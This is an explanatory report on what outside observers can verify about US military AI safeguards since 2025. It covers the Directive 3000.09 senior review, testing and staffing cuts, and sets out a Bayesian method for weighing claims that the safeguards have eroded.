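# What outside observers can verify about US military AI safeguard practice

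## The safeguards and the people who can see them

The United States military uses artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, in software that helps staff find targets, and in office work. In this report, a safeguard is any rule, office, review or test meant to keep such a system lawful, reliable and under human responsibility. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued its first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012 and has added other safeguards since.

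After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, critics began to claim that the Pentagon was letting its safeguards weaken. Officials and some outside experts reply that it has largely kept them. Few people on either side have seen a weapons review or a classified test report. The Pentagon publishes many of its rules but very little about how its staff apply them, so both sides rely on what becomes public, such as policy texts, audits and leaked memos.

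### What military AI covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current published version of its 2012 Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as many homing missiles, the operator picks the target and the weapon carries out the rest of the attack. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", which means that a person can step in and stop an attack. Writers often confuse these terms, which Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls imprecise at best.

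Autonomous weapons predate the debate over them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on them, points to the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Patriot missile battery, all of which can fire under set conditions without a human decision on each shot. Engineers wrote the rules those systems follow and can trace why one fired. Newer systems learn from data, and the group worries that nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those they trained on. Contrary to many press reports, US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any.

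Maven, a targeting software project the Pentagon began in 2017, picks out objects in drone video and other imagery so that analysts can find them faster. It is designed to make proposals and leave the decisions to people. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing press reports, says that Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, ran inside Maven during the 2026 war with Iran. Safeguards on this kind of software are hard to check because Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon in its own right. Until the Pentagon does that, a tool can influence many strikes without going through the review that a single new autonomous drone might need.

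The military is also adopting chatbots and agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) reports that a million people have entered nearly 40 million prompts into GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI service. Most of that use is presumably office work. But CDAO is also building a network of agents with Indo-Pacific Command, with the first "targeting agents" due within a year, so office tools and targeting tools are becoming harder to separate.

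Outsiders cannot say precisely how much AI the US military uses. *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published for Congress in October 2026, reports the Pentagon's own count of 378 AI uses as of February 2026. Other federal agencies have to submit inventories of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt, as GAO noted in a separate review of generative AI across the government.

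### The safeguards and the offices behind them

The best known safeguard is the senior review, which Directive 3000.09 requires for autonomous weapons not on a short list of exemptions, once before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, three top officials must agree that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that plans for testing exist and that the weapon will break off an attack, or ask an operator, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. In the second, three officials (two of them the same) must confirm that tests, training and controls have shown that the weapon meets these requirements. If the algorithms, the targets or the setting change substantially, an approved weapon must start the review process again.

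An outsider who learns that a drone never went through senior review can't conclude from that alone that there was a violation, because the exemptions are broad. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review, and neither do operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

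Two safeguards apply to AI in general. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its AI, which must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that staff define what a system is for and test it for that use throughout its life, and "governable" means, among other things, that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 the Pentagon turned the principles into a work plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, with 64 lines of effort. CDAO writes the guidance under that plan, but the military services and defense agencies do most of the work. According to GAO, they also have to find the people for it, so no single staffing figure covers every place where a shortage can arise.

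Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical requirements, while operational testing puts it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and tries to defeat it. Directive 3000.09 calls for both, whatever procurement route a weapon takes, and for further tests when the software changes. Military lawyers must also review whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A weapon in senior review needs a preliminary legal opinion before development and a complete one before fielding.

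The last safeguard is the commander. People who order or carry out an attack with these weapons must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and they may not use a weapon outside the terms of its approval. The Congressional Research Service explains that "human judgment" refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Much public argument misunderstands this. A person need not direct every shot, so an official can truthfully affirm human judgment over a weapon that chooses its own targets.

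Under the directive, and by GAO's description of CDAO, the work falls to these offices:

| Office | What it does |
|---|---|
| Under Secretary for Policy | Oversees policy on autonomy in weapons, receives requests for senior review, and decides at both stages |
| Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Decides before development, oversees developmental testing, and since August 2025 has CDAO under it |
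| Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Decides before fielding, and makes sure procurement rules require a written record when a weapon is exempt |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Decides at both stages, as the one uniformed officer among the reviewers |
| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Sets standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programs, and judges the results independently |
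| General Counsel | Coordinates legal review |
| CDAO, with its Responsible AI Division | Issues guidance on AI and its testing, and oversees the 2022 plan |
| Military services and Special Operations Command | Design and test the weapons, train operators, arrange legal reviews, and submit weapons for senior review |
| Combatant commanders | Use the weapons within the law and the terms of approval |

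### Who sees what

Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much its release could damage national security. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a certain level, but that person must also need the material for their job. For the most sensitive programs, they must also be on a list of named people. A cleared official may therefore know nothing about a weapon that colleagues in the same building are reviewing.

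"Controlled unclassified information" is material that is not classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy keeps from general release, such as a company's technical data. People need a proper official reason to read it, but not a clearance, and staff may not give it to a reporter. A test report on a safeguard can therefore be kept from the public even if it contains nothing classified.

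If an agency redacts a document by rewriting it instead of blacking out passages, readers may not be able to see where something is missing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an earlier audit of the Pentagon's AI planning, is the public version of a sensitive report from the month before. It omits information that the Pentagon, the organisation under audit, deemed sensitive. GAO discloses the cuts, but readers cannot tell whether they softened a finding.

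In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot program that uses AI to manage classification, and the memo behind it blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. It is too early to say whether more documents will reach the public as a result.

Of the observers outside the programs, the Pentagon's inspector general has the strongest position. The office is an internal watchdog with a legal right to staff and records, including classified records. The Secretary of Defense can halt an inquiry on certain national security grounds but then has to explain this to Congress. GAO's auditors, who work for Congress, can hold clearances, request documents and interview officials, and they publish much of what they find. They also rely on what officials tell them. Much of the October 2026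 audit's description of CDAO is based on statements by CDAO's own staff, and a careful reader will separate those passages from the ones where auditors counted or checked something.

Members of Congress have access to classified information by virtue of their office, but their staff need a clearance. In practice, the defense committees receive far more information than other members. By law, the Pentagon must tell those committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 and waivers under it. It must also give them a yearly report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A few dozen legislators and their aides may therefore already know the answer to a question that outside experts are still debating, but they may be unable to disclose it.

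Contractors know their own products best but may know little about how troops use them. Contracts and secrecy rules keep most of them from speaking publicly. Anthropic became an exception when it refused to drop two limits from its Pentagon contract, one against use in lethal autonomous weapons and one against domestic mass surveillance. As Nguyen and Horowitz recount it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the dispute made public the kind of contract term that outsiders rarely get to read.

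Journalists see what people give them. For example, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) draws on a one-page memo dated 30 November 2026 and addressed only to senior leaders and commanders. The public has the published directives, GAO's reports, budget papers, court files, official websites and press reports.

This leaves the public with almost no information about the senior review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. By 2023 officials were declining to discuss particular systems. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) recounts that the outlet asked over several months whether any weapon had been through the review. One senior official said that the process had started but could not say much, "because it's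 not unclassified". These officials served under President Joe Biden, so silence about reviews is not evidence that anyone has weakened them since January 2025. Because there is no earlier public count, outsiders also cannot compare numbers to show or rule out a fall in reviews.

### From January 2025 to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump takes office and revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Biden's separate memorandum on AI in national security, from October 2024, stays in force.
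- May 2025: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders staff cuts at DOT&E.
- August 2025: The Pentagon moves CDAO, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.
- December 2025: CDAO launches GenAI.mil. In the annual defense act, Congress requires the Pentagon to report any waiver under Directive 3000.09.
- January 2026: Hegseth issues an AI strategy that gives priority to speed. Under it, by GAO's account, responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.
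- February and March 2026: The Pentagon takes what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic over the two contract limits.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs a new memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which replaces Biden's. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.
- June 2026: Senator Mark Kelly adds a provision to the Senate's defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report.
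- Early July 2026: Hegseth has ordered a single manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top, according to Williams (2026), in *Under new management*.
- 3 September 2026: The 90 days run out. By early December no new text of the directive appears to have become public.
- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announces plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the services.
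- 14 October 2026: GAO publishes its audit of responsible AI at the Pentagon.
- 30 November 2026: The leaders of the project to build the new command set 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating, Vincent reports.

### The two claims

The continuity claim is that safeguards have not weakened since January 2025, and the erosion claim is that they have. People who make these claims are often arguing about different things, because a rule can remain official policy after the staff who carried it out have left. A policy and the people, money, expertise and authority needed to apply it can change independently.

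The strongest case for continuity begins with Directive 3000.09, which Trump's administration inherited and kept. The administration ordered an update only after a year and a half, when the text was due for revision anyway. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also called for rigorous testing and held commanders accountable at every level. On this view, the administration cut duplication. Hegseth justified the reductions at DOT&E as eliminating redundant functions, and Trump complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents.

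The most telling support comes from Michael Horowitz, who under Biden ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. He has no obvious reason to flatter Trump, and he finds "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. But he is judging the policy as written. In the same piece, Nguyen and Horowitz also report his doubt that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

The case that safeguards have eroded starts from that doubt. Reviews depend on staff, and *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported from the GAO audit that CDAO's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. With the cuts at DOT&E, two of the offices in the table above now have fewer people than their duties once seemed to require. Trump also rescinded the Biden memorandum along with its "associated guidance",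 and *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the new memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. CDAO, the office in charge of responsible AI, itself lists speed first among its aims and writes of "taking calculated risks" to deliver technology faster.

The staffing evidence is the hardest of these to dismiss, but it is incomplete. It shows that only three of the office's ten posts were filled in one particular month. To call that erosion, a critic also needs to know how many people worked there in January 2025 and what reviews or advice the Pentagon has gone without since.

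## How to turn a claim about safeguards into one that can be checked

Many public claims about safeguards rest on evidence as incomplete as that one staffing figure. Four steps help to sort them:

1. Name the safeguard and the system it covers.
2. Say which of five things the claim is about: the written policy, the capacity to carry it out, activity, compliance or effect.
3. If the claim is about change, find two comparable measurements, one from before 2025 and one from after.
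4. Ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

Two published claims can serve as test cases. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote that the Pentagon's guardrails had been "embraced by the Trump administration" and that Pentagon staff used them. Radha Plumb ran CDAO under Biden, and Michael Horowitz is the former official who later found mostly continuity in NSPM-11. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, says the Pentagon has "sharply curtailed" its work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. Both claims could be true, although they seem to conflict.

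### Name the safeguard and the system

Plumb and Horowitz say the guardrails include human oversight and accountability frameworks. They could mean Directive 3000.09, the five ethical principles of 2020, the 2022 work plan or something internal that outsiders have never seen. Some of these may have survived while others lapsed. The Brennan Center is more specific, but the testing it cites covers ships and tanks as well as AI. Staff cuts there weaken an AI safeguard only if the people who left would have worked on AI systems.

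The term "responsible AI" causes the most confusion. In January 2026, according to DefenseScoop, Hegseth defined it as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. An official who affirms the Pentagon's commitment to responsible AI may mean this definition, while a listener may think of the 2020 principles, which also call for testing and an off switch.

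The same problem affects claims about human control. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth's strategy does not explicitly rescind the Pentagon's preference for "meaningful human control". But that phrase is a term from the international debate on autonomous weapons, and the directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment". A critic who accuses the Pentagon of dropping meaningful human control is therefore holding it to a standard that its policy doesn't contain.

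### Say which of five things the claim is about

For the senior review, the five possibilities look like this:

| Subject of the claim | What it means for the senior review | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Directive 3000.09 still requires the review | The text in force, with its exemptions |
| Implementation capacity | Enough people have the skill, time and authority to run it | Staff lists, budgets, records of who may decide |
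| Activity | Officials hold reviews | A count, with dates |
| Compliance | The reviews meet the directive's requirements | Case files, read against the text |
| Effect | The reviews change, delay or stop weapons | Designs and decisions before and after review |

GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the rulebook federal managers call the Green Book, makes a similar distinction between the design of a control (a procedure meant to help an organisation meet its objectives), its implementation and its operation. To judge operation, managers ask whether people applied the control at the right times, consistently and as designed. They must also count the control as failing if the person in charge of it lacks the authority or competence to do it well. By that standard, a review is defective if the reviewer has no power to say no, even if every form is complete.

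A positive answer on one row of the table doesn't prove the next. GAO's follow-up to its 2022 audit of the Pentagon's AI planning shows how far a document can be from practice. GAO made seven recommendations and has marked six of them "Closed – Implemented", mostly because the Pentagon issued strategies, guidance and memos. One recommendation was for guidance that would monitor accountability for AI work and include performance indicators. GAO closed it after the Pentagon promised such indicators in a 2023 strategy and described a process for them in 2024 guidance. That was fair, since GAO had asked for guidance. But a reader could easily take "implemented" to mean that someone is now measuring performance, which the closure doesn't establish.

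Having a legal duty and a staff does not guarantee that the work gets done either. The Secretary of Defense may not cut planned civilian staffing without analysing the effects on seven areas, including readiness and workload, under a law that Congress tightened in the defense act for fiscal 2021. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) examined the 14 Pentagon organisations that had planned the largest cuts for fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Eleven had done some analysis, but some did not do it consistently or could not produce the paperwork. Officials said nobody had told them when and how to do it. If they are right, more staff alone would not have solved the problem.

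An agency can complete every required activity without meeting the standards set for it. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, had to prepare an inventory of its AI uses, plan updates, publish the inventory and appoint a responsible official. GAO's Harris (2025) told Congress in *Veterans Affairs* that the department did all four, but that the inventory contained incorrect data or omitted required data. Pentagon officials could likewise hold every senior review on schedule and still approve weapons whose test plans fall short of the directive.

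A safeguard's effect is the hardest thing to establish. Under the Green Book, a control can work as designed and still fail to achieve its aim because the design was poor. Counting rejections doesn't help much, because a senior review that has never stopped a weapon may approve weapons without real scrutiny, or it may be so strict that program managers fix or abandon weak designs before submitting them.

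Observers can conclude more from a negative answer than from a positive one. An office with no staff can't hold reviews, even if the directive requires them. The exception is a missing written policy, since experienced staff may keep following a procedure out of habit after someone has withdrawn the rule that required it.

The table shows that the two test cases don't necessarily contradict each other. Plumb and Horowitz make a claim about policy and activity, while the Brennan Center's claim is mainly about capacity. The Pentagon could have cut the number of people who test weapons but kept its rules, and its remaining staff could be using those rules.

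### Find a baseline

Most audits are a poor guide to change because auditors compare what they find with a standard rather than with the past. *Requirements*, the part of GAO's auditing manual that deals with evidence, lists four elements of a finding: the criteria (how things should be), the condition (how they are), the cause and the effect. Auditors can leave out elements that their question doesn't call for. The list doesn't include an earlier condition, so an audit can document serious non-compliance without showing whether it has got worse.

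In December 2025, eleven months into Trump's term, GAO published a critical report on how the Pentagon tests weapons, with 13 recommendations. Shelby Oakley, the GAO director responsible, told Military.com that the problems had persisted through numerous administrations over 35 years (*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities*, 2025). Oakley added, "We did not compare policies across administrations," so the report does not show that safeguards eroded under Trump.

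Even two figures may not be enough to check a claim. The same article reports that, as of June 2025, major weapons programs expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version, up from 10 years in May 2019. That is a real deterioration, but the presidency changed twice between those dates and the averages cover different sets of programs (79 and 82), so the figures don't show what happened after January 2025.

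The choice of date can also mislead. According to GAO, the Pentagon had just over 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025 and about 771,000 that September, a fall of about 3 percent. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026), citing the same audit, reported a loss of 78,000, or about 10 percent, over the whole year. The figures probably differ because many people who had agreed to resign were on paid leave until 30 September, so the September count still included them.

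A better comparison uses one definition and one method throughout. GAO counted how many of 40 Pentagon organisations planned civilian cuts in each budget year: 10 in fiscal 2023, 11 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. Defense One puts the number at 28 for the 2026 request, the first of Trump's new term. So planned cuts became more common, although they were not new. For DOT&E, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts authorised civilian posts just before Hegseth's order of May 2025, just after it and in January 2026. Unlike most public data, these counts isolate the effect of one order.

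Sometimes no baseline exists. GAO recommended in an earlier audit that the Pentagon work out who belongs to its AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish. A year later it had told GAO nothing further. There may therefore be no record of how many AI specialists the Pentagon has lost since January 2025.

A before-and-after difference still doesn't show who or what caused it. For example, the one recommendation still open from GAO's 2022 audit asks the Pentagon to define who is responsible for what in its AI work, and the delay in meeting it began under Biden and grew under the next administration. Biden's officials missed their own target for publishing the charter by a month, and left office without issuing the directive that was to follow it. The August 2025 reorganisation of CDAO then sent the charter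 back for revision. In August 2026, officials expected to finish by April 2027.

### Ask how likely the evidence would be anyway

Some evidence would turn up whether or not a claim is true, and such evidence should change few minds. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, makes this exact. In the form that the philosopher Christopher Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, derives it, with H for a hypothesis and O for an observation, it is:

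Pr(H|O) = Pr(O|H) × Pr(H) / Pr(O)

Pr(H) is the probability of the hypothesis H before the observation O, and Pr(H|O) is its probability afterwards. The observation supports H over its opposite only if it was more likely if H is true than if H is false, that is, if Pr(O|H) is greater than Pr(O|¬H).

The numbers in this example are invented. H is the claim that senior reviews continue as they did before 2025, and we start by giving it even odds. This means that out of 200 possible Pentagons, the reviews continue as before in 100 and have weakened or stopped in the other 100.

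An outsider now learns that Directive 3000.09 is still in force. Suppose this is true of 98 of the imagined Pentagons where reviews continue and 90 of those where they don't. The second number is high because keeping an old rule takes no effort, whereas changing it means notifying Congress. Reviews continue in 98 of the 188 Pentagons that fit the evidence, or 52 percent, so the outsider has learned almost nothing about whether reviews continue.

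Suppose instead that auditors report that the reviews don't comply with the directive. If they would report this in 20 of the possible Pentagons where reviews continue as before and in 80 of those where they don't, then 100 Pentagons fit the report. Reviews continue in 20 of those 100, so the estimated chance that they continue falls from 50 to 20 percent.

Withdrawal of the directive would be strong evidence that the reviews had stopped. On the same numbers, only 2 Pentagons with continuing reviews and 10 without them would have dropped the rule, so its withdrawal would lower the estimated chance that reviews continue to 17 percent. People are therefore right to watch for changes to the text, but the directive's survival is only weak evidence that reviews continue.

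The result also depends on the baseline. The estimate falls to 20 percent only if auditors seldom find non-compliance when nothing has changed. If the reviews were already poor before 2025, auditors might report non-compliance 60 percent of the time even with no further decline, and the same finding would lower the estimate only to 43 percent. The Brennan Center calls Biden's rules on AI risk "inadequate to begin with". The more accurate that judgment is, the less evidence of erosion a bad audit in 2026 would provide.

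Rough probabilities are often enough, even though nobody knows the true ones. If the 90 in the example were 80, the survival of the directive would still raise the estimate only to 55 percent.

GAO's manual offers some help in judging how likely a piece of evidence would be even if the claim were false. It advises auditors to trust what they inspect themselves more than what others tell them, and original documents more than copies. It also advises them to give more weight to testimony from people who can speak freely, know the subject directly and have no stake in it. By these standards, a spokesperson's assurance that reviews continue is weak evidence, because the Pentagon would probably issue it whether or not they did. Plumb and Horowitz, both from the previous administration, are stronger sources. But neither still worked at the Pentagon when they wrote, and their article argues that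 caution need not slow the adoption of AI, which is easier to argue if the guardrails are working.

Several reports of the same finding count as one piece of evidence. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) brought GAO's October audit to a wider audience through NPR but added no evidence for the audit's findings. A news story adds evidence only where the reporter found something the auditors had not.

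### When silence is evidence

In June 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, argued that failing to find banned weapons in Iraq was not evidence that there were none. Stephens disagrees. If inspectors searched, and were more likely to find signs of weapons if the weapons existed, then finding nothing made it less likely that the weapons existed. Similarly, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin suggests that no bear has visited, unless nobody looked or a friend in the cabin covers them up. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a 2017 psychology paper, says in its abstract that what people should infer from an absence depends on how strongly they expected that absence.

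For military safeguards, this means that a lack of public reports is evidence against a problem only where someone would have looked for it, found it and published it. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that the Pentagon waived the senior review last year. If a waiver had a 70 percent chance of becoming public (another invented number), a year without reports of one would lower the estimate to 23 percent. But the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees about waivers, not the public. If the chance of publication were 2 percent, a year without reports would leave the estimate just below 50 percent.

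GAO's December 2025 testing report did not examine whether policies got worse under Trump, so a defender of the administration can't cite the absence of such a finding as evidence of continuity.

Omissions from a document need the same care. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 never mentions the ethical use of AI, which is part of Defense One's case that ethics are "out". The omission is some evidence of priorities, because officials who still cared about the ethical principles would probably have mentioned them, even in a six-page AI strategy. It is much weaker evidence about whether the senior review continues, because a short strategy need not list every directive in force. The heading of the strategy's section on responsible AI, "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", is better evidence for Defense One's case than the omission.

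### Are smaller offices weaker?

Much of the evidence for erosion concerns staffing, and defenders of the cuts object that headcount is a poor measure. A smaller office may have lost only duplicated work, or it may have better tools. Plumb and Horowitz expect AI to cut the time it takes to draft contracts from weeks to hours, and it could similarly speed up parts of a safety review. Officials GAO interviewed for *Civilian Workforce* reported both early benefits from the 2025 cuts, such as better-organised offices, and strained capacity. GAO also found that DOT&E had streamlined some processes but was less able to oversee testing.

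An office that has shrunk does not necessarily do less. But efficiency means output for a given amount of staff and money, so people who claim it need evidence of output. For a safeguard, that would be the number of reviews, the problems that reviewers found and the share of those problems that engineers fixed before fielding. Speed alone is not enough, because reviewers can work faster by approving everything.

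The way the Pentagon made its cuts gives some reason for doubt. It approved about 53,200 deferred resignations in 2025, and a hiring freeze cut new civilian hires by about 59,500 compared with recent years. Managers who want to remove duplication choose which posts to close, but many of these employees chose to leave, and the freeze left vacancies unfilled wherever they arose, except in jobs the Pentagon exempted. Pentagon officials said the legal duty to analyse the effects of cuts applied to the deferred resignations but not to the freeze or the firing of probationary staff.

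An office can't judge a learning system if nobody left in it understands machine learning, however well organised it is. Plumb and Horowitz warn that the Pentagon could end up with too few people to work in the old way and without the AI tools to work in a new one.

Evidence of output could settle much of this, but Defense One reports that the Pentagon had no plan to assess how the cuts affected productivity. The lack of official findings of harm therefore does not show that the cuts were harmless. GAO recommended a plan for collecting and sharing lessons from the cuts. Officials agreed that they should have one but did not say whether they would produce it.

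## Reading the written policy

Written policy is the easiest part of a claim for an outsider to check, because the Pentagon publishes most of its general rules. People still get it wrong by citing an old version, mistaking a slogan for an order, or missing a memo that changed who does the work.

### How to find the text in force

Lasting Pentagon rules usually take the form of directives or instructions, which officials call issuances. The Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01, DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out how staff draft, approve and publish them. A check should start with the public list kept by the office that runs the system, the Department of War's *DoW Directives*. Each entry gives the directive's date, its latest change, any related memos and the office responsible. On 13 August 2026, the entry for Directive 3000.09 showed a date of 25 January 2023, no changes and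 no related memo.

The list's memo column is easy to overlook. The directive on the duties of the chief digital and AI officer dates from November 2024 and shows no changes, but the list includes a memo attached to it, apparently from 2025. Anyone who reads only the directive will miss whatever that memo altered. The directive on DOT&E has no memo and no change since February 2009. Its entry doesn't show Hegseth's staff cuts of May 2025, because the list records policy and doesn't track capacity.

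The document's first page shows who approved it and what it cancels. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) cancels the version of 21 November 2012. Checking this page helps because, in August 2025, an official web address almost identical to the current one still led to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), with some administrative changes from 2017. Outsiders need web archives to compare versions, since the Department of War's *DoW Issuances* page restricts cancelled texts to people with a department access card. Unofficial copies can be incomplete. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), from an online archive of AI policy, omits the flow chart that helps staff decide whether a weapon needs senior review.

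Memos from the Secretary can also bind the whole department, but the list has no separate entries for them. Reporters often call these memos directives. For example, Vincent (2026) used the word in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* for a 28 September memo on weapons that shoot down or jam drones.

Officials can also reissue a memo with corrections, as Hegseth did with this one on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a footnote explained that the new version drops references to a particular deputy general counsel. The correction changed how a safeguard works. Completed legal reviews now go to the General Counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force, and a sentence on coordinating a review before fielding is gone. The memo still requires legal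 reviews, but anyone relying on the October version would now describe the procedure wrongly.

The last check is whether a provision is mandatory or advisory. Directive 3000.09 says that certain weapons "must be approved", but only that staff "should" record an exemption both before development and before fielding. The 2012 version often used "shall" where the current one has "will", and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "shall" indicates a legal obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change was unintentional and followed the department's style guide. In Hegseth's memos, "I direct" introduces an order, while "we must" is often only encouragement. A presidential memorandum binds officials, but NSPM-11 states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so outsiders probably can't sue over a missed deadline.

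### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's best-known sentence requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "be designed to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment ...". The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", which officials have used in public.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The objection about who decides is only partly right. For weapons that need senior review, the reviewing officials decide, because they must verify at both stages that the level is appropriate. For exempt weapons, the military services that design them decide.

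The reviewers have seven things to verify at each stage. Grouped by subject, they are:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and tactics allow for it |
| Limits on an attack | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, and its design accounts for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target | No separate item |
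| Failures | The design makes them rare and limits the damage | Protections are in place, and staff monitor changes in setting, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the 2020 ethical principles and the 2022 work plan | Use of the AI will be consistent with both |
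| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The standard in the AI row has a weak point because part of it comes from two other documents. If officials rewrote the 2022 plan, the senior review would change without any edit to the directive.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
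- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

Except for the first, these exemptions cover only attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment. An autonomous sentry gun that chose human targets would therefore need the review, even if it were defending a base. The directive does not apply to cyber tools or mines.

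The definitions at the back help determine which weapons need senior review. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a missile that searches an area for any tank of that model is autonomous and would normally need the review. If a future version allowed operators to select a model, such missiles would become exempt, even if the paragraph on senior review stayed the same. Readers should therefore compare any new version with the old one line by line. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, compared it with the 2023 version in this way for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023).

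The definition of "fielding" covers operational use but not "testing, exercises, or experiments", so troops can try out an autonomous weapon in an exercise before it has passed the second review.

Finally, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive them "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require written reasons. But a waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the weapon still needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment.

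### What the January 2026 strategy orders

The AI strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January (Department of War, 2026) does not mention Directive 3000.09. It could still affect how officials apply the directive, because it changes what the department rewards and who can set rules aside.

Most of the memo's orders are about speed. Hegseth sets up seven "pace-setting" projects, one of which applies AI agents to battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. CDAO must report monthly on how fast the projects deploy their tools. It must also arrange for troops to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Hegseth also asks for measures of use and "mission impact", but not of errors, failed tests or harm to civilians. He tells staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

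One passage calls for the department to "eliminate blockers" to a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". This wording supports the claim that Hegseth wants testing to take less time. It doesn't show that he told anyone to skip testing, although critics could quote it as an order to get rid of it. Read literally, the passage calls for removing whatever delays testing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which implies that the earlier items, including testing, are themselves obstacles.

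The most consequential order may be the one for a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. The senior review is such a rule, unless Congress passes one of the bills that would write it into law. The memo does not say whether the board may waive the review. The directive gives that power to the Deputy Secretary, and a careful lawyer would probably say that the more specific rule prevails. But the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sets up the board, is also responsible for several of the safeguards that staff might call barriers, including the first stage of the senior review.

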